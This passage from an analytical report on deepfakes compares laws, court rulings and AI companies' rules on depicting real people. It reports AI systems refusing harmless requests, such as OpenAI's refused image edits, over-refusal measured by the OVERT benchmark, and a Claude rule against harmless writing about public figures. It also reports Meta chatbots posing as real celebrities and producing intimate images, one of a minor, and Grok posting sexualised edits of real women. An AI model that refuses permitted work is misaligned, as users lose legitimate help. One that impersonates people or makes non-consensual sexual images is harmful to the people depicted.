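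Allowing smaller type could answer the first objection. The second is stronger as an argument against the government dictating labels than as a claim that labels ruin jokes. *Hustler* printed its own disclaimer under the Falwell parody, and Kohls put one on the Harris video, so satirists evidently think some labels don't ruin the joke. But they chose the wording and position themselves, and AB 2839 would have taken that choice away. Europe's rule for evidently satirical works leaves satirists more of that choice.

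Mendez had already ruled against AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The challengers defended the result in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), arguing that AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

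### Minnesota and Montana

Kohls had less success in Minnesota, where he challenged a law against deepfakes of candidates. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, which covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. The judge thought that Kohls's parodies fell outside it because he had voluntarily labelled them, so Kohls had no standing to ask for an injunction. The label on his Harris video, however, had not satisfied California's law.

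Montana requires disclosures on some AI-generated campaign material. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the requirement as applying to negative political ads, which gives it much the same bias as AB 2839. In September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters blocked state officials from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. O'Neil's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that the dispute involved a political mailer, so the law could apply to printed pictures as well as videos.

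Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that complaints and official action during the primary gave Bartel good reason to fear prosecution. The court's order let him go ahead with advertisements for the November election. It protects only Bartel and the committee, so other campaigns must still follow the law or bring their own cases.

The rulings by Watters and Mendez make it risky for a state to single out critical fakes of politicians and prescribe a label for them, though neither held that voters have no interest in knowing which pictures are fake. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a company that refuses to generate the same pictures can lawfully make a distinction that California could not.

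### Real and invented children

American courts do not protect sexual images of real children as free speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appear to show children, because the main reason for banning images of real children is that making them involves abusing a child. Obscenity law can still apply to invented images. The Court did not rule on innocent photographs of identifiable children altered to make them sexual, but remarked that these affect the interests of real children.

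Most appeals courts that have since considered altered photographs of real children have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect them. Even if nobody abused the child to make the picture, its existence can still harm the child emotionally and damage their reputation. The courts distinguish these pictures from wholly invented ones by the presence of an identifiable victim, not by realism, since an invented image can be just as photorealistic. A private adult can be an identifiable victim too, but judges have long allowed legislators to protect children in ways that they would not accept for adults.

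### The president in the desert

On 23 July 2025 the animated comedy *South Park* ended an episode with a live-action public service announcement. In the story, President Trump has sued the town, and the townspeople have settled by agreeing to promote him. The announcement shows a photorealistic Trump trudging through a desert and stripping naked. His penis, which has eyes, then endorses the message. The episode mocked the programme's parent company, Paramount, which had just paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump.

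Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two months earlier. While it was still a bill, he told Congress he would use it himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

Trump would struggle to use it against *South Park*. The clip shows an identifiable person naked without his consent, and software produced the likeness. But a reasonable person viewing the clip as a whole could distinguish it from authentic footage by the eyes alone. The settlement and the president's treatment of the media are also matters of public concern. If Trump sued for emotional distress, he would also struggle under *Hustler*, since the parody of Falwell was at least as degrading and no reasonable person would take either one as fact.

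The result is less certain for a single frame, because the joke depends on the whole scene. Someone could crop out the eyes and post only a photorealistic naked president in the desert. That picture might well be indistinguishable from an authentic one, so its publisher would have to argue that it was a matter of public concern. A platform that received a removal request might take the picture down before learning whether that argument would succeed.

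In Europe, the lighter disclosure rule would apply to the *South Park* episode because it is evidently satirical. The Danish draft would exempt it, and the NO FAKES Act probably would too, unless a court decided that comic nudity counts as sexually explicit conduct. Although the artificial body is obviously a joke, a German court might be less lenient, because the 1987 decision about the pigs suggests that sexual degradation can outweigh satire even when nobody is deceived.

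If the same clip showed the private adult, almost all of these defences would weaken. A neighbour's body is not a matter of public concern, *Hustler* protects only parodies of public figures and officials, and it would be hard to say what the clip satirised. The eyes would still distinguish the clip from real footage, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban might not apply. This is a serious gap if Kirkpatrick and Benn are right that a sexual fake can wrong its subject without fooling anyone.

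The creators of *South Park*, Trey Parker and Matt Stone, own a deepfake studio, so they didn't need another company's image generator to depict a naked president. An ordinary user would need one, and in the EU the safety measures that the nudification ban requires would probably block the request before the user could explain that it was satire.

### What each rule turns on

The table lists the features that help decide whether each rule applies. Deception here means that the audience is likely to be misled, given the context and any label.

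| Rule | Medium | Realism | Deception | Sexual content | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hustler*, on parodies of public figures | Any | No | Yes | No | No |
| German photomontage decision | Photographs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal ban on forgeries | Images and video | Yes | Unclear if labelled | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, deepfake disclosure | Images, audio and video | Yes | No | No | No |
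| EU AI Act, text disclosure | Text on public matters | No | No | No | No |
| EU nudification ban | Images | Must resemble a real person | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | Audio and visual media | Yes | No | No | No |
| Danish draft of 2025 | Appearance and voice | Yes | Only as a limit on satire | No | Yes |
| NO FAKES Act (2025 bill) | Voice and visual likeness | Yes | Not for satire | Only as a limit on exclusions | Yes |

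## What rules have AI companies adopted, and what followed?

An American company can refuse to produce depictions of politicians that no American legislature could ban, and it doesn't have to explain why. In its prompt of 9 November 2026 for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes Claude as happy to write creative content about fictional characters, but as avoiding creative writing about real, named public figures and persuasive content that attributes invented quotations to them. The prompt gives no reason for either restriction.

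### Anthropic's rule about prose

Neither instruction is new. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German-language page for a more capable model, has the same rule in a prompt dated 1 September, and an older Anthropic prompt used almost the same words.

The rule covers only some Claude products. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, but not for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its office-work tool. The prompts don't apply to the API, so a developer could build a satire generator on Claude without this instruction, although the model's training and Anthropic's terms would still apply. Anthropic probably would not limit the instruction to its own apps if it thought stories about public figures were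 seriously dangerous in themselves.

The reason may be in a document that outsiders can't see. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention a tool for ending abusive conversations, but when Willison asked the model about that tool, its reply included detailed rules for using it. According to the reply, Anthropic adds more instructions depending on which features are switched on.

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, since a rule often suggests that the model used to do what it forbids. Some rules may also be responses to legal threats. Anthropic added a long passage about song lyrics to the Fable 5.1 prompt within days of news that two music publishers were suing it, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. One guess is that the rule about public figures similarly comes from a fear of libel. Another is that Anthropic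 wanted to seem politically neutral, since the Opus 5 prompt has a long section on treating all politicians alike, and it would be hard to write equally funny stories about all of them.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the "default stance" section of the same prompt, which has Claude decline only if helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A request that is merely edgy, playful or uncomfortable doesn't meet that standard. A comic poem about a prime minister stuck in a lift is playful and harms nobody, so the default favours writing it, but the rule about public figures favours declining. People usually read a specific instruction as an exception to a general one, which would mean declining the poem. But Anthropic uses "avoids" in the rule about public figures and "NEVER" in its rules about children, so Claude may have some room to make exceptions. The prompt leaves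 unclear which instruction takes priority.

Under this rule, Claude should avoid the story about the senator's bribe, even if it is clearly marked as fiction, and the news-style text with a made-up confession, at least if that text is meant to persuade. The rule covers only public figures, so it doesn't apply to a sexual story about the private adult. Claude would have to decide whether that story creates a concrete risk of serious harm, and it might well decline to write it. Still, the written rule protects the senator more explicitly than the private adult, while American libel law gives the private adult more protection.

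Anthropic doesn't offer a specialist image generator, but Claude can draw by writing code. The Fable 5.1 prompt forbids it to draw known characters, mascots or logos. In one of the prompt's examples, Claude declines a parent's request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog because that would be Sonic. Willison tried the same request and got a skateboarding axolotl instead. The drawing rule doesn't mention real people, and the rule about public figures covers only writing. Read literally, the prompt stops Claude from drawing Sonic and from writing a story about the senator, but not from drawing a cartoon of the senator. Realism can't explain the difference, since neither a story nor a cartoon drawn in code could pass for a photograph.

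### OpenAI's opt-out list

When OpenAI launched its image generator in March 2025, Jang explained the company's policy reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that images are "visceral" and can delight or shock people more than text does, and that they cross language barriers and make complex ideas clear at once. She wrote that the staff therefore felt more responsibility when setting this policy than they had at other launches.

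OpenAI moved away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas, although this belief might suggest stricter rules for pictures. Jang gave two main reasons: AI company employees shouldn't decide what other people may create, and they can easily picture a harmful use of a new tool while failing to imagine the harmless uses a ban would prevent. She allowed one clear exception, for people under 18, where the company chose stronger protections.

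Jang's claim is about emotion, and she cites no research for it. The experiments comparing video with text mostly measured belief, attitudes and memory, so they don't test her claim directly. A picture could upset its subject or amuse its audience much more than a story does, even if the picture convinces no one that the event happened.

The company offered an opt-out list for people who didn't want to appear. They have to know the list exists and ask to join it before somebody makes the picture. The list works best for famous people. A model can produce a senator's face from a typed name because the senator appears in many photographs. A private adult's face usually gets into the system when somebody uploads a photograph, and a list of names does little to prevent that.

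OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (22 July 2025) set a separate rule for uploads, which barred users from editing images or videos of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Users also could not create pictures to impersonate, harass or intimidate someone, or hide their use of AI. The same page offered the opt-out form to public figures.

Under the July rules, whether a user needed consent depended on how they made the picture. A user who uploaded a friend's holiday photograph and asked for a cartoon version needed the friend's explicit consent, even though nobody could mistake the result for a photograph, but a user could type the senator's name and ask for a photorealistic portrait without anyone's consent. This distinction is hard to justify as a way to prevent deception, but it makes some sense on Benn's view that an edited photograph keeps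 a material connection to the person in it. The consent requirement also protects private people, whom the opt-out list mostly misses, although OpenAI can't check whether the friend agreed.

### The terms now in force

The current version of OpenAI's usage policies, which took effect on 20 November 2026, does not repeat the ban on editing. Its main rule about real people is the likeness clause, which prohibits using someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about whether it is authentic. A copy of the policies printed on 3 October 2025 already contains this clause, and the company describes the latest revision as mainly about children, high-stakes decisions and the use of its models to train other models.

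Under this clause, the labelled picture of the senator is probably acceptable and the unlabelled one is not. Other parts of OpenAI's policies apply to any medium and forbid defamation, harassment, impersonation and "non-consensual intimate content". The fake news report about the senator could break the rule against defamation even though it is text. It is less clear whether a sexual story about the private adult counts as intimate content, because the policies don't define the term.

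OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which covers the model's own behaviour, says that the assistant should not generate erotica except where the context makes it appropriate, such as in scientific, historical or artistic work. The rule covers text, audio and images alike. In an accompanying note, OpenAI writes that it is exploring how to let adults generate erotica while "drawing a hard line" against harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

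That note could lead to different treatment of pictures and prose. As long as the model refuses all explicit material, private adults are protected from both explicit images and explicit stories about them. If OpenAI lets adults have explicit stories, its rule against sexual deepfakes would still apply, but a written story about a real person isn't a deepfake, and OpenAI would need to decide whether to treat it as one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. They mention new guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other things, but no change to the rule on sexual deepfakes.

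OpenAI set stricter rules for voices. ConductAtlas' *Public Image No Rights Outside Services*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that new OpenAI terms appeared in October 2026 with a feature called Prompt-to-Voice. Users must get express consent before reproducing anyone's voice, must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must not remove OpenAI's markers of its origin. Unlike the likeness clause, which requires consent only if a use could confuse people, the voice rule always requires it. A clearly labelled clone of the senator's voice would therefore break the rule if the senator had not consented.

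### Sora 2 and the move towards consent

OpenAI launched the video app Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*, the company let users make videos of real people and left celebrities to opt out, which "backfired". But in a joint statement with Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI said that living people had always had to opt in before anyone could use their voice and likeness. On that account, the app's videos of Cranston, who had not agreed to appear, were a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. The company expressed regret for the videos and promised to strengthen its protections.

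Dead people had fewer protections from the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on 17 October, in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, that the company had stopped users from re-creating King after his daughter, Bernice A. King, complained about disrespectful videos. OpenAI kept the opt-out approach for other dead people rather than extending the ban to them. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) quotes the company as saying that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that representatives or estates could ask it not to use a person's likeness.

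The pressure came mainly from people and companies that had an organization to represent them. King has an estate, Cranston has a union, and the film studios' trade association complained that users were making videos of the studios' characters. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* points out that many celebrities are creative workers with a livelihood to protect. It also says there is little reason to think that pornography's share of deepfakes has fallen since 2019. The people in pornographic deepfakes rarely have a union to negotiate for them, although the sexual content was already forbidden.

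By the following spring, the company had a system based on consent. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, explains that people could create a "character" from their own face and voice, choose who could use it, and withdraw permission later. They could see every video that included their character, even other users' unpublished drafts, and delete any of them. An optional stricter setting limited videos that put them in embarrassing situations. Sora blocked depictions of public figures unless they had set up a character themselves. Users could also animate a photograph of friends or relatives after confirming that everyone in it had agreed, and OpenAI applied tighter limits to these videos than to videos of characters.

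OpenAI treated video more strictly than still images. A user could generate a still of a public figure unless that person had opted out, but a video needed the person's permission. OpenAI said it had tightened its policies "given Sora's greater realism" and the addition of movement and sound. This is a clear example of a company basing a refusal policy on realism, and it matches the ranking suggested by Story and Jenkins's idea of phenomenal immediacy.

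The system had little time to prove itself, because Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes. OpenAI responded with filters, and their results suggest why a company might prefer to judge a picture after making it. In standard mode, the filter that checked the picture caught 87.3% of forbidden images, while the one that checked the request caught 77.2%. In thinking mode, the figures were 76.9% and 47.8%.

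### Google, Midjourney, Meta and xAI

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, dated December 2024, applies to all media. It forbids non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure in order to deceive people. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, so it permits a novel about a senator and, in principle, a labelled picture of one. In practice, Google has sometimes been much stricter about pictures. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini assistant from generating any images of people after users got historically inaccurate results, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. When it restored the feature six months later, it still excluded photorealistic images of identifiable individuals.

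In March 2024, before the American presidential election, Midjourney, which makes images and video but not text, blocked users from generating pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The rule depended on the person and the date, so it presumably blocked obvious cartoons of the two candidates as well as convincing fakes.

Meta's rules covered chatbots as well as pictures. They prohibited direct impersonation of a celebrity but allowed parodies if the creator labelled them. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's apps were hosting flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Swift "parodies". In Reuters' tests, the bots often insisted they were the real celebrities, and when asked for intimate pictures,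 some produced photorealistic images of the celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. One bot based on a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company permits images of public figures but that its policies are meant to prohibit nude, intimate or sexually suggestive ones. He blamed the pictures on enforcement failures. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots, some labelled as parody and some not, shortly before Reuters published its story.

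The chatbots are a hard case for any policy that separates writing from realistic depictions. They produced mostly text, but a conversation in which "Taylor Swift" flirts with the user is closer to an impersonation than to a story about her, because there is no narrator or plot and each reply seems to come from her. A "parody" label at the top does little if the bot's replies keep contradicting it. Kirkpatrick's idea of authorship, that people should be the only source of performances that carry their identity, seems to explain the objection to these chatbots better than realism does.

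### Grok's edits of real photographs

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 forbade users to depict people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". At the end of that year, users of X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to put her in a bikini or transparent underwear. Grok then posted the edited picture publicly, often beneath the original, where she and her followers could see it.

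The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures don't show how many of the pictures were edits made without consent, since some users were altering pictures of themselves or of invented people. Even if only a small fraction were, the number of victims would be very large.

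On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, which reduced its use but let subscribers continue. Within a week, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The EU banned nudification apps partly in response to the feature.

The written rule had almost no effect. It applied to users, and the company had not trained Grok or set its filters to enforce it. It was also too narrow, since a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't pornography and many of the edits therefore arguably complied. A policy that refused only misleading images would have allowed these edits, because the request was usually visible above the picture and everyone reading the thread could see that it was fake. The rule that X adopted in January depends instead on who is in the picture and how much of the body it shows.

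### Fake paparazzi pictures

The deceptive version followed later in the year. Tech Times UK's *Fake AI Photos of Callum Turner With Dua Lipa* (2026) reported on 2 November that accounts on X were taking genuine paparazzi photographs of male celebrities, using AI to remove the men's clothes, and posting the results as real. Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, found eleven days later that the trade was much wider. Accounts had made celebrities look emaciated or pregnant, or shown them kissing someone other than their partner. At least one fake showed a celebrity's 14-year-old child smoking.

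The pictures were convincing because the makers usually started with a real photograph and changed only a detail, such as a waist, a bottle or a companion, leaving the street, clothes and light as they were. This resembles the German case of the executive whose head a magazine had stretched by 5%, except that here the alteration was the point of the picture. One account posted photographs of the singer Miley Cyrus looking unhealthily thin and blamed her divorce. A week later it posted others in which she was several sizes larger, made by putting her face on a photograph of the actress Lena Dunham.

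Much of the harm came from the captions. A thin woman on a pavement could be ill, tired or just thin, and the captions added a breakup, a miscarriage or an affair. If an AI company had been asked for only one of the two, the picture would have looked like a modest change to somebody's weight, and the caption like celebrity gossip.

Dupré says the accounts posted the pictures to make money. They were verified, which lets them earn a share of X's revenue when a post spreads, and many commented on each other's pictures, perhaps to spread them further. She doesn't say how many pictures there were, how many people saw them, or which companies' tools made the pictures. It is therefore unclear whether a company's refusal policy failed or the makers used a tool without one.

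On 1 December, Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, examined photographs that appeared to show Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course. The photographs had spread on Threads, X and Instagram, where people identified her as one of the president's aides. One popular detection site rated the image "93% real", and another also gave high confidence that it was genuine. A more reliable service found an invisible watermark showing that the pictures came from OpenAI's tools.

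The watermark worked, but only for someone who knew which detector to use. The refusal policy may also have worked as designed. A picture of a public figure kissing an adult isn't nude or violent, and a filter that checks only the request and the picture can't detect whether somebody will present it as news. The likeness clause in OpenAI's terms forbids posting it that way without the subjects' consent, but the company's filters apparently didn't cover the case. A picture of a public figure can also harm somebody else. Here, viewers identified the woman as a real aide, although the face wasn't hers.

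### Requests refused by mistake

These incidents all involve companies that allowed too much. Refusing too much gets less attention because it leaves no picture to spread. Jang gives two examples from before the 2025 launch, when OpenAI's model refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. The refusals implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. But the account made Cyrus look heavier too. That edit can be a harmless joke when users make it to their own photographs and abusive when they make it to someone else's, so a company that judges only the edit will get one of these cases wrong.

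OVERT, a benchmark released in 2025 by a group including researchers at Berkeley, was designed to measure such refusals. It tests image generators with 4,600 prompts that look harmful but aren't, in nine categories, and 1,785 that are harmful. The group found that leading generators often refused the harmless prompts. But an average over nine categories doesn't show how often a generator wrongly refuses to depict real people. In OpenAI's own tests of its 2025 generator, the chat model's refusals blocked additional acceptable requests mainly when those requests resembled attacks.

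Companies also try to train models not to refuse needlessly. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The assistant should provide the office contact details, and OpenAI treats it as a violation if the assistant refuses to share information about people "even if they're public figures". If the user then asks for the mayor's personal number, the assistant should decline. The rule restricts some kinds of information about a real person without making the person a forbidden subject.

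Such tests can miss the harmless requests that Anthropic's rule about public figures turns away. A benchmark counts a refusal as a mistake when the request is harmless, but a company checking its model against its own rules would count a refused poem about the prime minister as correct. Anthropic says that a different set of safeguards, which redirects some cybersecurity and biology requests from its Fable models to Opus 5, triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catches harmless requests. The prompt includes no such rate for stories about public figures. Without one, nobody outside the company can say how many satirists, teachers or novelists the rule has turned away, or how many fake quotations it has prevented.

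### The rules by company

The dates are those of the policy document, news report or company decision, so some rules are older, and others may have changed since.

| Company | Text about real people | Images and other realistic depictions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude apps avoid creative writing about named public figures and persuasive text with invented quotations from them (November 2026) | No specialist image generator; the published rules on drawing with code cover known characters and logos (September 2026) |
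| OpenAI | No defamation, harassment or impersonation (November 2026) | No photorealistic image or voice used without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity (November 2026); opt-out form for public figures (July 2025); express consent for cloned voices (October 2026) |
| Google | No impersonation meant to deceive without disclosure (December 2024) | The same rule, plus a ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (December 2024) |
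| Meta | No direct impersonation by chatbots; parody allowed if labelled (August 2025) | Public figures allowed, but not in nude, intimate or sexually suggestive images (August 2025) |
| xAI | No violation of a person's privacy or right of publicity (January 2025) | No pornographic likenesses (January 2025); no edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing (January 2026) |
| Midjourney | No text product | Blocked pictures of Biden and Trump before the 2024 election (March 2024) |

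## Which lines could a refusal policy draw?

Meta's ban on suggestive pictures of public figures depends on content, OpenAI's likeness clause considers both consent and deception, and Midjourney's 2024 block depended on who the person was. When a policy mixes several tests, it is hard to tell which one produced a good or bad result. The table lists seven possible rules separately, each in one sentence that a model could apply to a request.

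| Rule | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Medium | Write about real people, but do not make images, videos or voice recordings of them. |
| Realism | Do not make anything that an ordinary viewer or listener could take for a real recording of a real person. |
| Deception | Do not depict a real person doing something they did not do if the likely audience would take it as fact. |
| Content | Do not put a real, identifiable person in an invented sexual scene, in any medium. |
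| Consent | Do not depict a real person, in any medium, unless that person has agreed to it. |
| Public role | Depict public figures, but not private people. |
| Added expression | Do not depict a real person unless the work adds substantial expression of its own. |

A content rule could also cover violence or crime, but sexual scenes are the usual example.

### Medium and realism

The medium rule is hard to misapply because it depends on whether the model is about to write text or call an image tool, not on what the user claims about their intentions. A model that follows the rule never makes a deepfake. But it also refuses to draw the caricature of the senator, which misleads nobody, and it writes the fake news report with the invented confession.

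The realism rule gives a better result for the caricature. The best argument for it is Crippen's finding that people treat camera images as records and paintings as products of imagination. The rule is also practical, since a model can choose a drawn style before making the picture and a filter can check the result. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user tong-118 asked the company to draw this line by treating traditional fine art differently from photorealistic pictures of public figures. The reply offered to log the idea but promised no change.

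The realism rule again handles the news-style text worst, because no text can pass for a recording. Taken literally, the rule also forbids a photorealistic portrait of the senator sitting at a desk, so a company would probably limit it to depictions of events that didn't happen. The model would then have to know what did happen, which is harder because fakes often mix truth with invention. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a video of Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance". The video was AI-generated, but Vance had asked for another chance at a summit.

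### Deception and the foreseeable audience

In *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, Flattery and Miller (2024) argue that making or sharing a fake is dishonest when someone intentionally distorts the facts as they see them in a context they understand to be factual. They count a context as factual if the person believes that accuracy is relevant and that many people will probably expect it. A historical novelist who invents events isn't dishonest, because readers don't expect everything in a historical novel to be true.

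Sharing the same file can therefore be honest in one place and dishonest in another. Flattery and Miller think it is probably not dishonest to post a convincing fake on a forum that everyone knows is for deepfakes, unless the person posting hopes it will spread to places where people will believe it. They do consider it dishonest to post the fake unlabeled on an ordinary social network while not caring whether anyone believes it. They compare this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is speaking without caring whether one's words are true.

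Flattery later reworded the definition in *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes*, published on the Blog of the APA. In the new version, a dishonest person distorts the facts to "others who she reasonably foresees will be in her audience". The new wording suits a refusal policy better because a company can estimate who will see a picture more easily than it can find out what a user believes about the context.

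Both definitions concern the person who makes or shares the fake. A model that draws a picture on request isn't asserting that the scene happened. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, similarly applies its honesty rules only to Claude's own sincere statements and treats helping someone else deceive people as a question of avoiding harm. Under the deception rule, a model therefore has to predict what another person will do. Sometimes the request shows the user's intent, as when they want grainy security-camera footage or ask how to remove a watermark, but more often the user just describes the picture.

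The deception rule gives its worst result for the private adult. If everyone who sees the sexual picture knows it is fake, it deceives nobody, so the rule allows the model to make it. Flattery and Miller are unsure whether it is dishonest to make a pornographic deepfake with no intention of sharing it. They lean towards saying it isn't, but stress that it may be wrong for other reasons.

### How pictures and stories lose their signs of invention

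Flattery and Miller think that a label probably makes sharing a deepfake honest if the person adds it to prevent deception and believes it will work on viewers of sound mind. That belief is hard to hold sincerely, because many viewers miss opening titles and closing credits, and anyone can crop out a small watermark. Someone who shares a picture publicly can foresee that some people will receive a copy without the mark, and those people are still part of the intended audience. By contrast, if you tell an exaggerating friend about a fish you caught, you can foresee that he will distort the story, but the people he tells were never your audience. On this reasoning, the labelled picture of the senator is easier to defend in a class handout than in a public post.

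Platforms also fail to show labels. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The results depended partly on the tool used. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. The audit was in March 2026, before the EU's labelling requirements applied, so the rates may have risen since.

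A story about the senator can carry signs of invention in every paragraph, and removing them would mean rewriting the text.

This difference between stories and pictures doesn't always hold. A user can copy one line of dialogue, in which the senator says "I took the money", and post it as a real quotation. Nothing then marks the line as fiction, just as nothing marks a picture whose caption has been cropped out. Some pictures, on the other hand, are obviously fake without a caption. Flattery and Miller mention a 2019 video that put the actor Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body, which most reasonable viewers would not take as genuine. A photorealistic picture of a senator riding a flying pig would be just as obviously fake. Policy writers should therefore consider how easily someone could separate a depiction from the signs that it is invented. This is usually easier with a picture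 than with a story, but it can be even easier with a single quotation.

Some people miss even clear signs that a video is fake. In November 2026, Lead Stories fact-checked a video of a crowd at an anti-immigration protest in Gosport, England, even though the caption said the video was AI-generated. Two months earlier, it had fact-checked an altered satirical video of Trump making kissing noises in front of Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders. These fact-checks suggest that some people were confused, but they don't show how many.

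### Content, consent and public role

The best argument for the content rule is that a sexual depiction can hurt its subject even if nobody believes it. The rule also rarely gets in honest users' way, because someone who wants a sexual story or picture rarely needs a real person in it. Sexual requests are easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell whether the person in them is real. An uploaded photograph or a full name with an employer is strong evidence that the person is real, while a first name alone is not. The rule's worst result is the unlabelled video of the senator, which it permits because nothing in it is sexual.

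The consent rule is consistent with Kirkpatrick's view that people have authority over their own faces and voices, and it protects people whether or not they are famous. Its main difficulty is that a model can rarely observe consent. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tested what assistants do when they are told whether the person has consented. In the test, a fictional company asked to use pictures of Ren's own face in an advertisement or a conference programme, and each request came with a record showing whether Ren had agreed.

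When the prompt included a rule requiring valid permission, five assistants made no wrong approvals in 540 runs where permission was missing or invalid. They correctly identified cases where Ren had withdrawn permission or had agreed only to a different use. When the prompt gave no rule and only asked for an image-generation brief and a caption, they complied in 12 of 75 runs without valid permission. ChatGPT accounted for nine of the 12 and added a caveat to the material each time.

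The assistants also sometimes treated an AI-generated likeness of Ren as if it showed no real person. When a record described the picture as AI-generated and no permission was on file, they approved 5 of 15 requests on that reasoning. When the record also named the company as the owner of the file's copyright, they approved 8 of 15. Ren recommends stating explicitly that a likeness rule covers any depiction of an identifiable person, including an AI-generated one. Otherwise, a user could generate a plain portrait of someone and then upload it as a picture of no real person. The study used one person's face and did not test image generation, so it shows that this mistake happens but not how common it is.

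Consent can also come with conditions. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues for an opt-in that would let creators keep control over their style and likeness. An actor might agree to appear in a documentary but not in an advertisement, and a single yes or no couldn't record that. For the senator's caricature and the marked story, though, any consent requirement is a problem because it gives politicians a veto over satire.

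The public role rule reflects the idea that powerful people should have to put up with more comment than private people, as *Hustler* and American libel law also require. A model can usually recognise a senator's name, but may struggle with a local councillor or a teacher who appeared in one viral video. The rule's worst result is again that it permits the unlabelled video of the senator, and it also forbids a birthday poem about a friend. Anthropic's instruction on creative writing is nearly the reverse of the rule.

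### Added expression

The rule on added expression adapts the *Comedy III* test. It favours people who make something new out of a public person and gives no special protection to a bare copy of a face. The prompt shows how much the user wants to add, but not necessarily the film, article or post where the result will appear. Users could also satisfy the rule by adding plot to the prompt. The rule works worst for an elaborate sexual scene about the private adult, because every invented detail counts in favour of allowing it.

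### The rules applied to the twelve cases

"Depends" means that the answer depends on facts unavailable to the model, or that the rule is too vague to settle the case. The last column shows how many rules clearly require refusal and how many clearly allow the request.

| Case | Medium | Realism | Deception | Content | Consent | Public role | Added expression | Refuse–allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
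| Senator: news-style text | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Disagree, 2–5 |
| Senator: marked story | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Disagree, 1–6 |
| Senator: caricature | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Disagree, 2–5 |
| Senator: labelled photorealistic image | Refuse | Refuse | Depends | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Depends | Disagree, 3–2 |
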